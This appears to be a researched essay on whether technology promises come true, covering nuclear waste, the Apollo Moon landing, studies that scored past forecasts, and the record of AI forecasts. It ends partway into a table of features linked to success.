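A 1977 Swedish law barred utilities from fuelling new reactors until they had either a reprocessing contract or a safe method of disposal. Either way, they had to show where the waste would go. The industry produced its first detailed plan within about a year, and by 1983 it had developed the method of burial in copper, clay and rock that Finland now uses. This is good evidence that a deadline with consequences speeds up engineering. The law did much less to speed up construction, since Sweden began building its repository only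 in 2025. A 1976 California law also bans new reactors until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their waste, but one state's ban put little pressure on Congress.

American officials had deadlines and plenty of money, so a lack of pressure can't be the whole explanation. Congress's decision to impose the site on Nevada probably did more damage than the NRC's confidence that the waste problem would be solved. But the policy of building reactors first and solving the waste problem later made the failure easier to accept. Critics see the same approach in the release of AI systems before anyone can reliably align them. With nuclear waste, the failure was tolerable because spent fuel is compact, stays where people put it and becomes less radioactive with time.

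Success at storing waste on the surface has even weakened the case for a repository. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC in 2014, asked why the country needed one if indefinite surface storage had such small effects. She still wanted a repository, and according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, she dissented in part because the NRC's study had not considered what would happen if institutions stopped looking after the waste. *Surface storage of used nuclear fuel* (Adams, 2014), written by a nuclear advocate, instead urged Congress to stop work on a repository, on the grounds that future generations will have better technology and cooler fuel. Under the NRC's assumption about how often casks need replacing, storing the fuel until it is no more radioactive than its ore would mean replacing every cask about a thousand times.

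## The Moon landing

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". Two Apollo 11 astronauts walked on the Moon on 20 July 1969 and returned to Earth four days later, five months before the decade ended.

Americans had hardly any experience of spaceflight when Kennedy spoke. NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* notes that Alan Shepard had become the first American in space only on 5 May, on a flight that did not reach orbit. It lasted fifteen minutes. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had already circled the Earth on 12 April. Robert Gilruth, whose team would have to produce the spacecraft, was on an aeroplane when he heard about the new goal, and later said he had been aghast.

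### Choosing a race to win

On 20 April 1961, before settling on the Moon, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Johnson consulted the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, among others. Von Braun (1961) replied in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* that the Soviets could launch a small orbiting laboratory that year and might soon send one man around the Moon. But landing a man and bringing him back would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviets' best, and neither country had one. He therefore thought the United States had "an excellent chance" of landing first.

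Kennedy would have preferred a more useful goal. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, quoted in *Planning for a Lunar Journey* (Logsdon, 1970), remembered him saying that he would have chosen an equally dramatic feat on Earth, such as desalting the ocean. Kennedy picked the landing partly because engineers told him they could do it, whereas the cancer campaigners of 1969 picked their goal because the disease killed so many people. A goal is more likely to be achieved if people choose it because it is feasible than if they choose it because it is important.

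Planners had been giving dates for a landing since 1958. Most of the dates below come from Logsdon and from *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft. The 1975 date comes from the *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960), which the President's Science Advisory Committee wrote for President Eisenhower.

| Date of forecast | Source | Expected landing | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
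| April 1958 | US Air Force | By the end of 1965 | $1.5 billion |
| Early 1960 | NASA's long-range plan | After 1970 | No separate figure |
| December 1960 | Eisenhower's science advisers | About 1975 | $26–38 billion, beyond the cost of flying around the Moon |
| February 1961 | NASA committee under George Low | 1968–70 | About $7 billion |
| 22 April 1961 | NASA, to Johnson | 1967 at the earliest | $33.7 billion for all of NASA's work over ten years |
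| 29 April 1961 | Von Braun | 1967 or 1968 | Well over $1 billion extra in the first year |

Between December and April the expected landing date became about eight years earlier, although nobody had made a relevant discovery. Part of the change came from assuming more money. The science advisers had supposed that work on a giant rocket called Nova would run seven years behind work on the smaller Saturn, but a richer programme could develop both at once. Politics also mattered, because Gagarin had flown and Johnson was pressing NASA for ambitious proposals. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, gave Kennedy a date of 1966 or 1967. James Webb, NASA's head, wanted a proper study first. Work on NASA's *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, a plan for a first attempt in 1967, began on 2 May and finished after Kennedy's speech.

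The planners agreed more about what kind of problem they faced. Low's committee found that "no invention or breakthrough" was necessary. Low had been arguing for a landing since 1959, so his judgment alone would be weak evidence. But Eisenhower's advisers, who saw no purely scientific case for sending people into space, also thought NASA's plans were well worked out. Logsdon doubts that Kennedy could have announced a date if major technical unknowns had remained.

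The deadline also had some slack. According to Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, a draft of Kennedy's speech gave 1967 as the target, and NASA asked for the end of the decade instead. If Kennedy had kept the earlier date, Apollo would be another example of a promise fulfilled late, in this case by two years.

### What engineers knew and what they had to learn

Newton's laws were enough to calculate a path to the Moon. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had worked out the basic theory of rockets by 1898, and by 1961 both superpowers had long-range missiles that used it. NASA was already developing the huge F-1 engine for the Moon rocket's first stage. In December 1959 it had chosen liquid hydrogen as the fuel for Saturn's upper stages. Logsdon thinks that without that choice, experts would probably not have told Kennedy that a landing was possible by 1967.

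Engineers had much less experience with four other parts of the journey:

- **Rendezvous.** Nobody had steered one spacecraft to meet another. Eisenhower's advisers described the technique as being at a preliminary stage of study.
- **Guidance.** A returning capsule had to enter the atmosphere at an angle between about 5.5 and 7.5 degrees. A steeper path would crush the crew, and a shallower one could send them back into space.
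- **Heat.** A capsule returns from the Moon at about 11 kilometres per second, compared with 7.8 from a low orbit, so each kilogram carries twice as much energy. Some theorists predicted that radiation from the hot gas would rule out the blunt shape of the existing Mercury capsule. Laboratory experiments by NASA's Clarence Syvertson suggested otherwise.
- **Long flights.** A landing mission would take at least eight days, and Gagarin had been up for less than two hours.

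Engineers could state each of these gaps in knowledge as a question and design a test to answer it. HIV researchers, by contrast, did not know which immune response they needed.

### Leaving the way home in orbit

In 1961 most planners expected to use one of two routes. A single large Nova rocket could send a large spacecraft straight to the lunar surface and back, or several smaller rockets could meet in Earth orbit to assemble or refuel one. John Houbolt and colleagues at NASA's Langley laboratory argued for a third route, lunar orbit rendezvous, in which the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two men down and brought them back to it.

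The advantage follows from the rocket equation. To change its speed by Δ*v*, a rocket whose exhaust leaves at speed *u* needs

starting mass / final mass = *e*^(Δ*v*/*u*)

Descending from lunar orbit takes a change in speed of about 2.1 kilometres per second and returning to orbit about 1.85, a total of 3.95. The lander's exhaust speed was about 3.05, so the ratio of starting mass to final mass is *e*^(3.95/3.05), or 3.65. Each kilogram that makes the round trip needs 2.65 kilograms of fuel, even before counting tanks and engines. Apollo 11 left a ship of about 17 tonnes in lunar orbit, including the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home. Taking this ship to the surface and back would have used another 45 tonnes of fuel, roughly the load that the Saturn V, the rocket NASA eventually built, could send towards the Moon. Langley Research Center (1961) described the saving from leaving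 a ship in orbit as a "marked reduction" in the weight that had to leave the Earth.

Houbolt's critics objected that the crew could come home if a rendezvous failed in Earth orbit, but two men would die if it failed at the Moon. Von Braun had told Johnson that the Soviets might need as long to develop orbital rendezvous and refuelling as to build a giant rocket. He nevertheless came round to Houbolt's plan in June 1962, and NASA adopted it the next month. The plan let NASA launch each mission with a single Saturn V, and the agency never built Nova.

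Low's committee had considered only the other two routes. Kennedy's promise still held after the change because he had named a destination and a date without saying how to get there. In the same speech he proposed developing both liquid and solid fuel boosters until it was clear which was better.

### One unknown at a time

By 1963 NASA had sent six astronauts up in one-man Mercury capsules. It then flew ten two-man Gemini missions in 1965 and 1966, largely to practise the techniques Apollo would need. Meanwhile, robot probes photographed the Moon, and in 1966 one probe, Surveyor 1, showed that the surface could bear a lander's weight.

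| Flight | Date | What it did for the first time in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury-Atlas 6 | February 1962 | Put an American in orbit |
| Gemini 5 | August 1965 | Kept a crew up for eight days |
| Gemini 6A and 7 | December 1965 | Brought two spacecraft together |
| Gemini 8 | March 1966 | Docked with another craft |
| Apollo 4, no crew | November 1967 | Flew the Saturn V and tested the heat shield at lunar return speed |
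| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | Carried a crew in the Apollo ship |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | Took a crew into lunar orbit |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | Flew the lander with a crew, near Earth |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | Took the lander to about 15 kilometres above the Moon |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | Landed |

The Moon program used staged testing, in which engineers try partial versions of a solution while they can still recover from a failure. On Gemini 8, in Earth orbit, a stuck thruster set the craft spinning about once a second. Neil Armstrong stopped the spin with a separate set of thrusters and splashed down the same day, which he could not have done from the Moon.

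Von Braun's team wanted to test the Saturn V one stage at a time, but George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed programme, ordered them to fly the whole rocket at once. Eisenhower's advisers had wondered whether sixteen flights would be enough to prove a smaller Saturn safe for a crew. The Saturn V carried a crew on its third flight, even though it had shaken violently on its second and two engines had shut down early. Mueller's approach saved a great deal of time, but it was risky.

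### The fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the first crewed Apollo spacecraft. The rocket beneath them held no fuel, so NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. A fire broke out, probably because of faulty wiring. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The fire raised the pressure further, which held the inward-opening hatch shut, and all three men died.

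Mercury and Gemini crews had also breathed pure oxygen, without a fire, and NASA had taken this as stronger evidence of safety than it was. In April, a review board's report criticised the wiring, the flammable materials in the cabin and the lack of preparation for an emergency. Engineers then fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, protected the wiring, and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad.

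No American flew in space for the next twenty months. The fire probably delayed the landing by less than that, because the lander was late anyway. Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations, later doubted that NASA would have reached the Moon in the 1960s without the fire, because the pause let engineers correct many other faults. Nobody can check his claim, but it shows how little confidence he had in the original spacecraft.

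### What it cost

Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, has reconstructed Apollo's accounts and puts its cost from 1960 to 1973 at $25.8 billion, or about $257 billion in 2020 dollars. The White House budget office's historical tables show that NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4% in 1966 and fell to 2.3% by the year of the landing. The historian Roger Launius counts 376,700 contractor employees on the work in 1965, up from 36,500 in 1960, in addition to NASA's own staff of more than 30,000.

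Kennedy had told Congress to expect $531 million in the first year and another $7–9 billion over the following five. In April, Webb had given a range of $20–40 billion over ten years, which proved accurate. NASA's planners of 1960, who expected a landing only after 1970, had assumed that the agency's 1967 budget would be at most $1.6 billion. It was almost $5 billion.

### Mars, and the Moon again

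In September 1969 a committee under Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed landing people on Mars next, with possible dates in the 1980s that depended on funding. President Nixon did not fund it. In a Gallup poll that summer, 53% of Americans opposed spending money on a Mars landing and 39% supported it. The two projects loosely resemble an experiment, since they had the same agency and the same engineers, and only the funded goal succeeded.

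But Mars was also a much harder problem. In 1960 the President's Science Advisory Committee had judged a crewed flight even to the vicinity of Mars to be about ten times as difficult as a lunar landing. It thought chemical rockets could not make the trip, and that protecting a crew from radiation and keeping them alive for months or years would also be serious problems. Apollo had solved few of these problems. More money would certainly have brought a Mars landing closer, but there is no good reason to think it would have brought one by the 1980s.

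The return to the Moon is a better comparison, because a landing is known to be possible. In 2004 President George W. Bush set a target of 2020, and in 2019 the Trump administration set one of 2024. NASA missed both. *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* reports that NASA's current programme, Artemis, sent four people around the Moon in April 2026, three and a half years after its first flight, which was uncrewed. The next mission, Artemis III, was supposed to land, but NASA (2026) now plans to use it to test systems in low Earth orbit in 2027. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reported that by October officials were again aiming for the middle of that year. Live Science compares the added test to Apollo 9.

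The landing is now due in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will not choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin until tests show which is better.

Artemis has had less money than Apollo. NASA's inspector general expected it to cost $93 billion by 2025, roughly a third of Apollo's cost after inflation. Dinner (2026), in *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*, describes large cost increases on equipment that NASA has since abandoned. Isaacman (2026), defending his own reforms in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, blames inertia, misplaced priorities and decades of bad decisions, and denies that "more time, more money, and flying less" make the work safer. He points out that NASA went from Apollo 7 to Apollo 11 in nine months, and he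 expects China to be able to land astronauts within three years.

Lack of money therefore explains some of the delay, as it does for fusion, but Congress had also stopped treating the Moon as urgent. Kennedy's successors kept paying for his goal through most of the 1960s because the Soviet Union might reach the Moon first. Once the United States had landed first, NASA cancelled the last three planned landings.

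### What Apollo did not have to do

Kennedy's goal stayed fixed for eight years, and anyone with a television could tell whether NASA had met it. If he had promised American leadership in space instead, officials could have argued indefinitely about whether they had succeeded. It is therefore far too broad to conclude from the Moon landing that any problem will be solved if it is funded.

The Apollo engineers had only natural obstacles to overcome. The Soviets could have won the race, but they couldn't make the landing harder, and the Moon did not adapt to each new rocket the way a tumour adapts to a drug. Apollo also didn't need millions of people to change how they lived. This partly answers the economist Richard Nelson's question of why a Moon landing proved easier than solving social problems.

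Apollo also never had to be cheap. Its six landings cost about $4.3 billion each in the money of the time, and its only customer, the US government, had agreed to pay before anyone knew the price. A fusion company, by contrast, has to produce electricity at a price that utilities will pay, and an air taxi company has to attract passengers.

In his speech, Kennedy also asked for an extra $23 million to speed up Rover, a nuclear rocket that might "some day" carry people beyond the Moon. He gave no date for its first flight. Engineers ran about twenty reactors in the Nevada desert, and many of the tests went well. The government cancelled the work in 1973 because nobody was planning a journey that needed it.

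## How often forecast technologies arrived

Of the seven cases, only the Moon landing met its original deadline. That may reflect which promises people remember, so the cases need checking against larger collections of forecasts. Researchers have several times gathered many forecasts and scored all those that could be judged. The success rates they found range from 10% to more than 80%, mostly because they counted different things as success.

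### Japan's thirty-year questionnaires

The largest collection of such forecasts comes from Japan, where the government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. A Delphi survey polls experts in several rounds and shows them the earlier answers before each new round. Panels of specialists first write several hundred "topics", which are short statements of what people might achieve in the next thirty years. Thousands of researchers and engineers then say how important each topic is, when they expect it to happen and what stands in the way. The median answer becomes the expected year. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth. Its *第12回科学技術予測調査* (2024) describes the twelfth, which had about 836 topics and looked ahead to 2055.

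The wording of a topic usually specifies whether a phenomenon must be explained or a technology must be developed, put to practical use or widely used. For example, "Development of an HIV vaccine", from the fifth survey, could be fulfilled before most people had received the vaccine.

The second round tends to make the experts' forecasts more cautious and more similar. Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that in the tenth survey it moved the median year for about a fifth of the topics, generally two or three years later, and narrowed the spread of answers for about half. But experts can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Shortly before Dolly the sheep was announced in February 1997, respondents to the sixth survey predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015.

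About twenty years after each survey, new panels of experts judge whether its topics are fully realised, partly realised or not realised. NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* contains the first such assessment. It covered 530 of the 644 topics from 1971 and found that 64% had been at least partly realised. The assessors included the topics forecast to be realised before 1991 and seem to have added later ones only if they had already been realised, which would have raised the share somewhat.

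Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009, though the share fully realised was much lower. The figures below cover each survey's topics about twenty years after the survey. They come from a *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research organisation.

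| Survey | Topics in the survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% may reflect a change in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting by experts. The institute notes that later surveys had more topics about explaining phenomena and about widespread use. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so panels often rated those topics partly realised.

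The criteria for the middle category were lenient. Panels could use it if part of a topic had been achieved, or if the topic had been achieved from some points of view. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from 1992 that panels judged to have come more than five years early, all only partly realised. They include an explanation of ageing that doctors apply in anti-ageing therapy, and artificial intelligence that mimics human thought. Few people in 2009 would have said that either problem was even partly solved.

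The assessors also did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because they often could not establish when a topic had been realised. A technology that experts expected to arrive in 1987 but that arrived in 2005 counts the same as one that arrived on time. The 70% is therefore evidence for the claim that a problem will be solved eventually, but hardly any evidence on whether it will be solved by a given date. The share also seems unlikely to rise much further. Yokoo found that topics moved from partly to fully realised over time, but that the unrealised 30% hardly shrank, because people had either found these topics too hard or stopped needing them.

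The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) reassessed the fifth to seventh surveys, and Kuroki and Yokoo (2023) published the full results in *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*. The assessors looked first for press releases and news reports showing that each topic had been achieved, then asked specialists about the doubtful ones. Again, about 70% of the 1,596 topics had been at least partly realised. This figure slightly understates the surveys' record, because the only topics included from the fifth survey were 147 that an earlier panel had judged unrealised.

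### Why topics failed

Japan's panels also recorded why each unrealised topic had failed. The usual reason was technical difficulty, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine and health care. Respondents to the fifth survey had named technology as a main constraint on 83% of the topics, so people at the time saw most of them as technical problems. Many were solved at least in part, but those that weren't had mostly failed for technical rather than political reasons.

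Cost was another major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space. In communications, a different technology often met the need first. In 1992, the experts expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to reach almost every country by 2004. The network failed, but by then people were getting what they wanted from the internet.

Some topics match the famous cases closely. The 1992 experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, which failed for technical reasons, and practical disposal of high-level nuclear waste by 2009, which failed for social ones. They expected an established treatment for AIDS in 2006, ten years after combinations of drugs began to work. Means of stopping cancer from spreading round the body appeared in survey after survey:

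| Survey | Expected year |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 |
| 2009 | 2023, and 2032 for general use |

Where one of the earlier surveys gives two years, two separate panels asked about the topic. For more than thirty years, the predicted date stayed roughly fifteen to twenty years away, much like the dates in the fusion forecasts.

Success also differed by field. Computing and communications, which includes machine translation, had a high share of fully realised topics. Transport and energy, which include flying cars and fusion, had low shares of both fully and partly realised topics. Health and medicine did well if partly realised topics are counted, even though it includes the HIV vaccine and the cancer topic whose forecast date kept moving later.

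### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight technologists score the list. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), each judge marked each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that left the judge wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. Forecasts with an average mark of 2 or lower counted as accurate.

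The judges found about 45 of the hundred forecasts accurate. They rated cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business and television broadcast directly from satellites highest. The lowest ratings went to human hibernation and to digging and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field.

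Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They called a second list of "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that five-to-one odds mean a probability of 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the innovations on the main list at least that likely. This reading could be too strict, since they wrote elsewhere in the book that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But a reader in 1967 who took "very likely" at face value would have been wrong more often than right.

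### Right about the year

Albright's rule allowed a technology to arrive at any time before the century ended. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a much stricter rule to score about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event came no more than 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, but an event in 1995 would be too early to count.

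By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. That is about one in seven, the same rate as in the seven famous cases if only the Moon landing counts as a success. The match is partly luck, but it gives no reason to think those cases had an unusually low success rate.

Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when. Forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. But this comparison leaves out events that never happened, because they have no date to compare. It therefore excludes the most over-optimistic forecasts, and is weak evidence against the idea that forecasters are too optimistic.

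In 2018 the same firm repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 761 forecasts of ten years or more from sixteen well-known documents, such as reports by the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Researchers could check 435 of them, which covered population and economics as well as technology. By the 30% rule, 152 of the 435 succeeded (35%), including 47 of the 128 about technology (37%). Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than those for ten.

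The same firm, using the same rule, found that 14% of long-term technology forecasts succeeded in one collection and 37% in another. The choice of documents probably explains much of this difference, since Open Philanthropy had picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour. Success rates for single documents varied even more. *Outlook for Space*, in which NASA extended numerical trends, got 19 of 28 forecasts right. In a 1964 RAND Corporation study, one of the first large Delphi surveys, fewer than one in five forecasts succeeded. Mullins tried and failed to build a model that would predict a forecast's accuracy from its features.

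### Available somewhere by 2020

The most favourable results come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory. It collected 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a thriller. Ten senior army scientists rated each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

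A prediction counted as entirely true if anyone in any developed country had tested and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or tried one in the field. Wide adoption and use in war were not required. This rule sensibly separates engineering from politics, but it would also count the flying car as a success in 1949. The judges also knew in 2018 that they were rating the kind of work they had spent their careers on, and that some of it might still arrive in the two years left. However, Kott and Perconti made the test harder in one respect by changing every "it is possible, if research succeeds" to a plain "will".

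### How much the scores can teach

Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, but was disappointed. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives seven reasons why it is hard to learn much from such studies.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody has kept the figures needed to check them.

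It is also hard to tell how good the forecasters were. They seldom gave probabilities, so we can't tell whether a score of 50% was worse than they expected. Hardly anyone recorded what an ordinary educated person would have guessed, so nobody knows how easy the forecasts were. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their forecasts, so they had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser adds that the studies can't establish what made some forecasts better than others, because none of them was an experiment. Nobody knows how closely the old forecasts resemble the ones people need today.

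These objections weaken a base rate less than they weaken a comparison of forecasters, because we can count how often expected technologies arrive without knowing whether the experts were skilful or lucky. The doubt about resemblance still matters, though, and so does the vagueness, because it leaves so much for the judge to decide.

Assessments of famous futurists depend on who does the scoring. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, paid a research firm to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did impressively, Heinlein badly and Clarke somewhere in between. Karnofsky concluded that the record of futurists "seems fine", meaning that it gives no reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. Later that year Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored a different group and found that most of those who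 had made checkable predictions were right 10% of the time or less. Luu also thought the scoring Karnofsky relied on was too generous.

Karnofsky and Luu were partly answering different questions. Karnofsky asked whether the record is so bad that forecasting is pointless, while Luu asked whether futurists are accurate enough to be worth believing. If 30 or 40% of predictions were correct, the answer to both questions could be no. But the scores also depend on who does the scoring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil marked 86% of his own predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong put the figure at about 42%, and Luu, using a somewhat different set of predictions, put it at 7%.

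### Experts who said it could not be done

All these collections consist almost entirely of predictions that something will happen. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation, because the score can't include technologies that nobody predicted. It also can't include experts' mistaken claims that something is impossible.

Simon Newcomb, the leading American astronomer of his day, argued in October 1903 that a practical flying machine was probably out of reach. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine makes its wing area four times as large but its weight eight times as great, so a design that works at the size of a bird may fail at the size of a person. He did not accept birds as proof that such a machine was possible, because a bird doesn't have to carry a pilot. The Wright brothers flew that December. Newcomb's geometry was correct, but lift also grows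 with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support its weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. This requires a light and powerful engine, and petrol engines had just become light and powerful enough.

Ernest Rutherford also had a good argument when he dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Physicists were then splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. A hit could release far more energy than the proton carried, but almost every proton missed, so the method used much more energy than it produced, and it still does. Rutherford did not foresee that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus and release more neutrons, which would split others. Fission was discovered in 1938, and Fermi's reactor ran four years later. Like Bar-Hillel on translation, Newcomb and Rutherford had sound objections to the methods they knew, but they wrongly assumed that the same objections would apply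 to future methods.

Clarke retold Newcomb's story in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) as an example of what he called a failure of nerve. But he picked his examples because they were wrong. Other negative claims have held up. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since. Nobody seems to have scored a fair sample of such claims. The closest is a small study of mental health care that Kott and Perconti describe. In 1981 forecasters sorted eighteen developments into nine that would happen within thirty years and nine that would not, and they were right about thirteen.

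Japan's surveys give a better idea of how often experts are too cautious. When panels looked back after twenty years, they found that 20–30% of the topics forecast for later dates had already been at least partly realised. The share was higher in the life sciences, where 29 of the 46 topics that experts in 1992 had forecast for after 2010 had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009.

### Too much of AI, then too little

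Forecasts about artificial intelligence have been badly wrong in both directions. In a November 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They had some grounds for confidence because their program had already proved 38 theorems from a standard work on logic, but those theorems were elementary and already known.

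The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists the chess forecast as falsified, because the best programs of 1968 were well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon had expected programs to succeed by imitating the way people think, but Deep Blue won largely by examining some 200 million positions a second. The theorem forecast came true about as late, if judged leniently. In 1996 a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, though mathematicians could dispute whether the result was important. By 2026 AI systems had proved several of the best-known conjectures in mathematics, which fulfilled the forecast beyond dispute, almost sixty years late.

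Other pioneers were also wrong. In 1965 Simon expected machines to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. The archive contains only failures, so it can't provide a success rate. But the forecasters were leading researchers, and many people came to assume that AI would always take longer than its promoters said.

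In recent years, forecasters have often underestimated progress in AI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked experienced forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected a score of about 13%, and the result was 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

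In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. He himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

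Some forecasters did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, first found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that to about 75%. At that speed, the progress they had expected in twelve months would take sixteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks a dozen of the most prominent public predictions. Of the five settled by August, only the Olympiad medal prediction had come true. The anonymous compilers chose the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, so this doesn't contradict Todd.

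Todd's scoring covers a short period and mostly concerns test scores and revenue that were already rising fast, so it provides little evidence about forecasts made decades ahead. It does show that a field's record can mislead. Anyone who learned from Simon and Minsky to discount AI forecasts would have been right for about half a century, but wrong in the period Todd scored.

### Which figure to use

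The success rate depends mainly on what has to happen:

| What counts as success | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fully realised about twenty years after the survey | 10–28% | Japan's first five surveys |
| Long-term technology forecast comes true close to its date | 14% or 37% | Fye and colleagues; Mullins |
| A good prediction that came true by 2000 | About 45% | Albright |
| At least partly realised about twenty years after the survey | 64–84% | Japan's first five surveys |
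| A working version exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% on average | Kott and Perconti |

The top two rows of the table suggest that well under half of forecasts with a date come true on time. The odds are better than even for the claim that people will eventually make substantial progress, which the bottom two rows cover. People who say that technical problems get solved and people who say that technologists' promises are worthless can therefore both cite the record correctly.

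These figures can't be used as the probability that a new problem will be solved. The forecasts are not a random sample of problems, because experts listed things they thought worth listing and, mostly, achievable within about thirty years. Nobody knows whether a new problem is as hard as the typical one on their lists. The rates also differ so much between fields and documents that an average may describe none of them.

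A base rate can mislead because it depends on how a technology is classified, as the HIV vaccine shows. In 1992, experts in a Japanese survey of more than a thousand topics expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. About two-thirds of the topics in surveys of this kind had been at least partly realised, and medical topics had done better still. But HIV was also one of the ten diseases in Yaqub's most difficult group, none of which had a good vaccine. Depending on which of these classes was used, the base rate for the vaccine would have ranged from about 70% to nearly zero.

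## Which features went with success

A base rate is useful only if the past cases resemble the new one in ways that matter. The table marks the seven cases on nine features that a well-informed person could have judged at the time of the promise. A "yes" in any row should make success more likely. Each heading gives the year of the promise. For flying cars, this is the year of Uber's 2016 promise, because Henry Ford's 1940 promise gave no date.

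| Feature | Fusion (1955) | Translation (1954) | Flying cars (2016) | Cancer (1969) | HIV vaccine (1984) | Nuclear waste (1984) | Moon (1961) |
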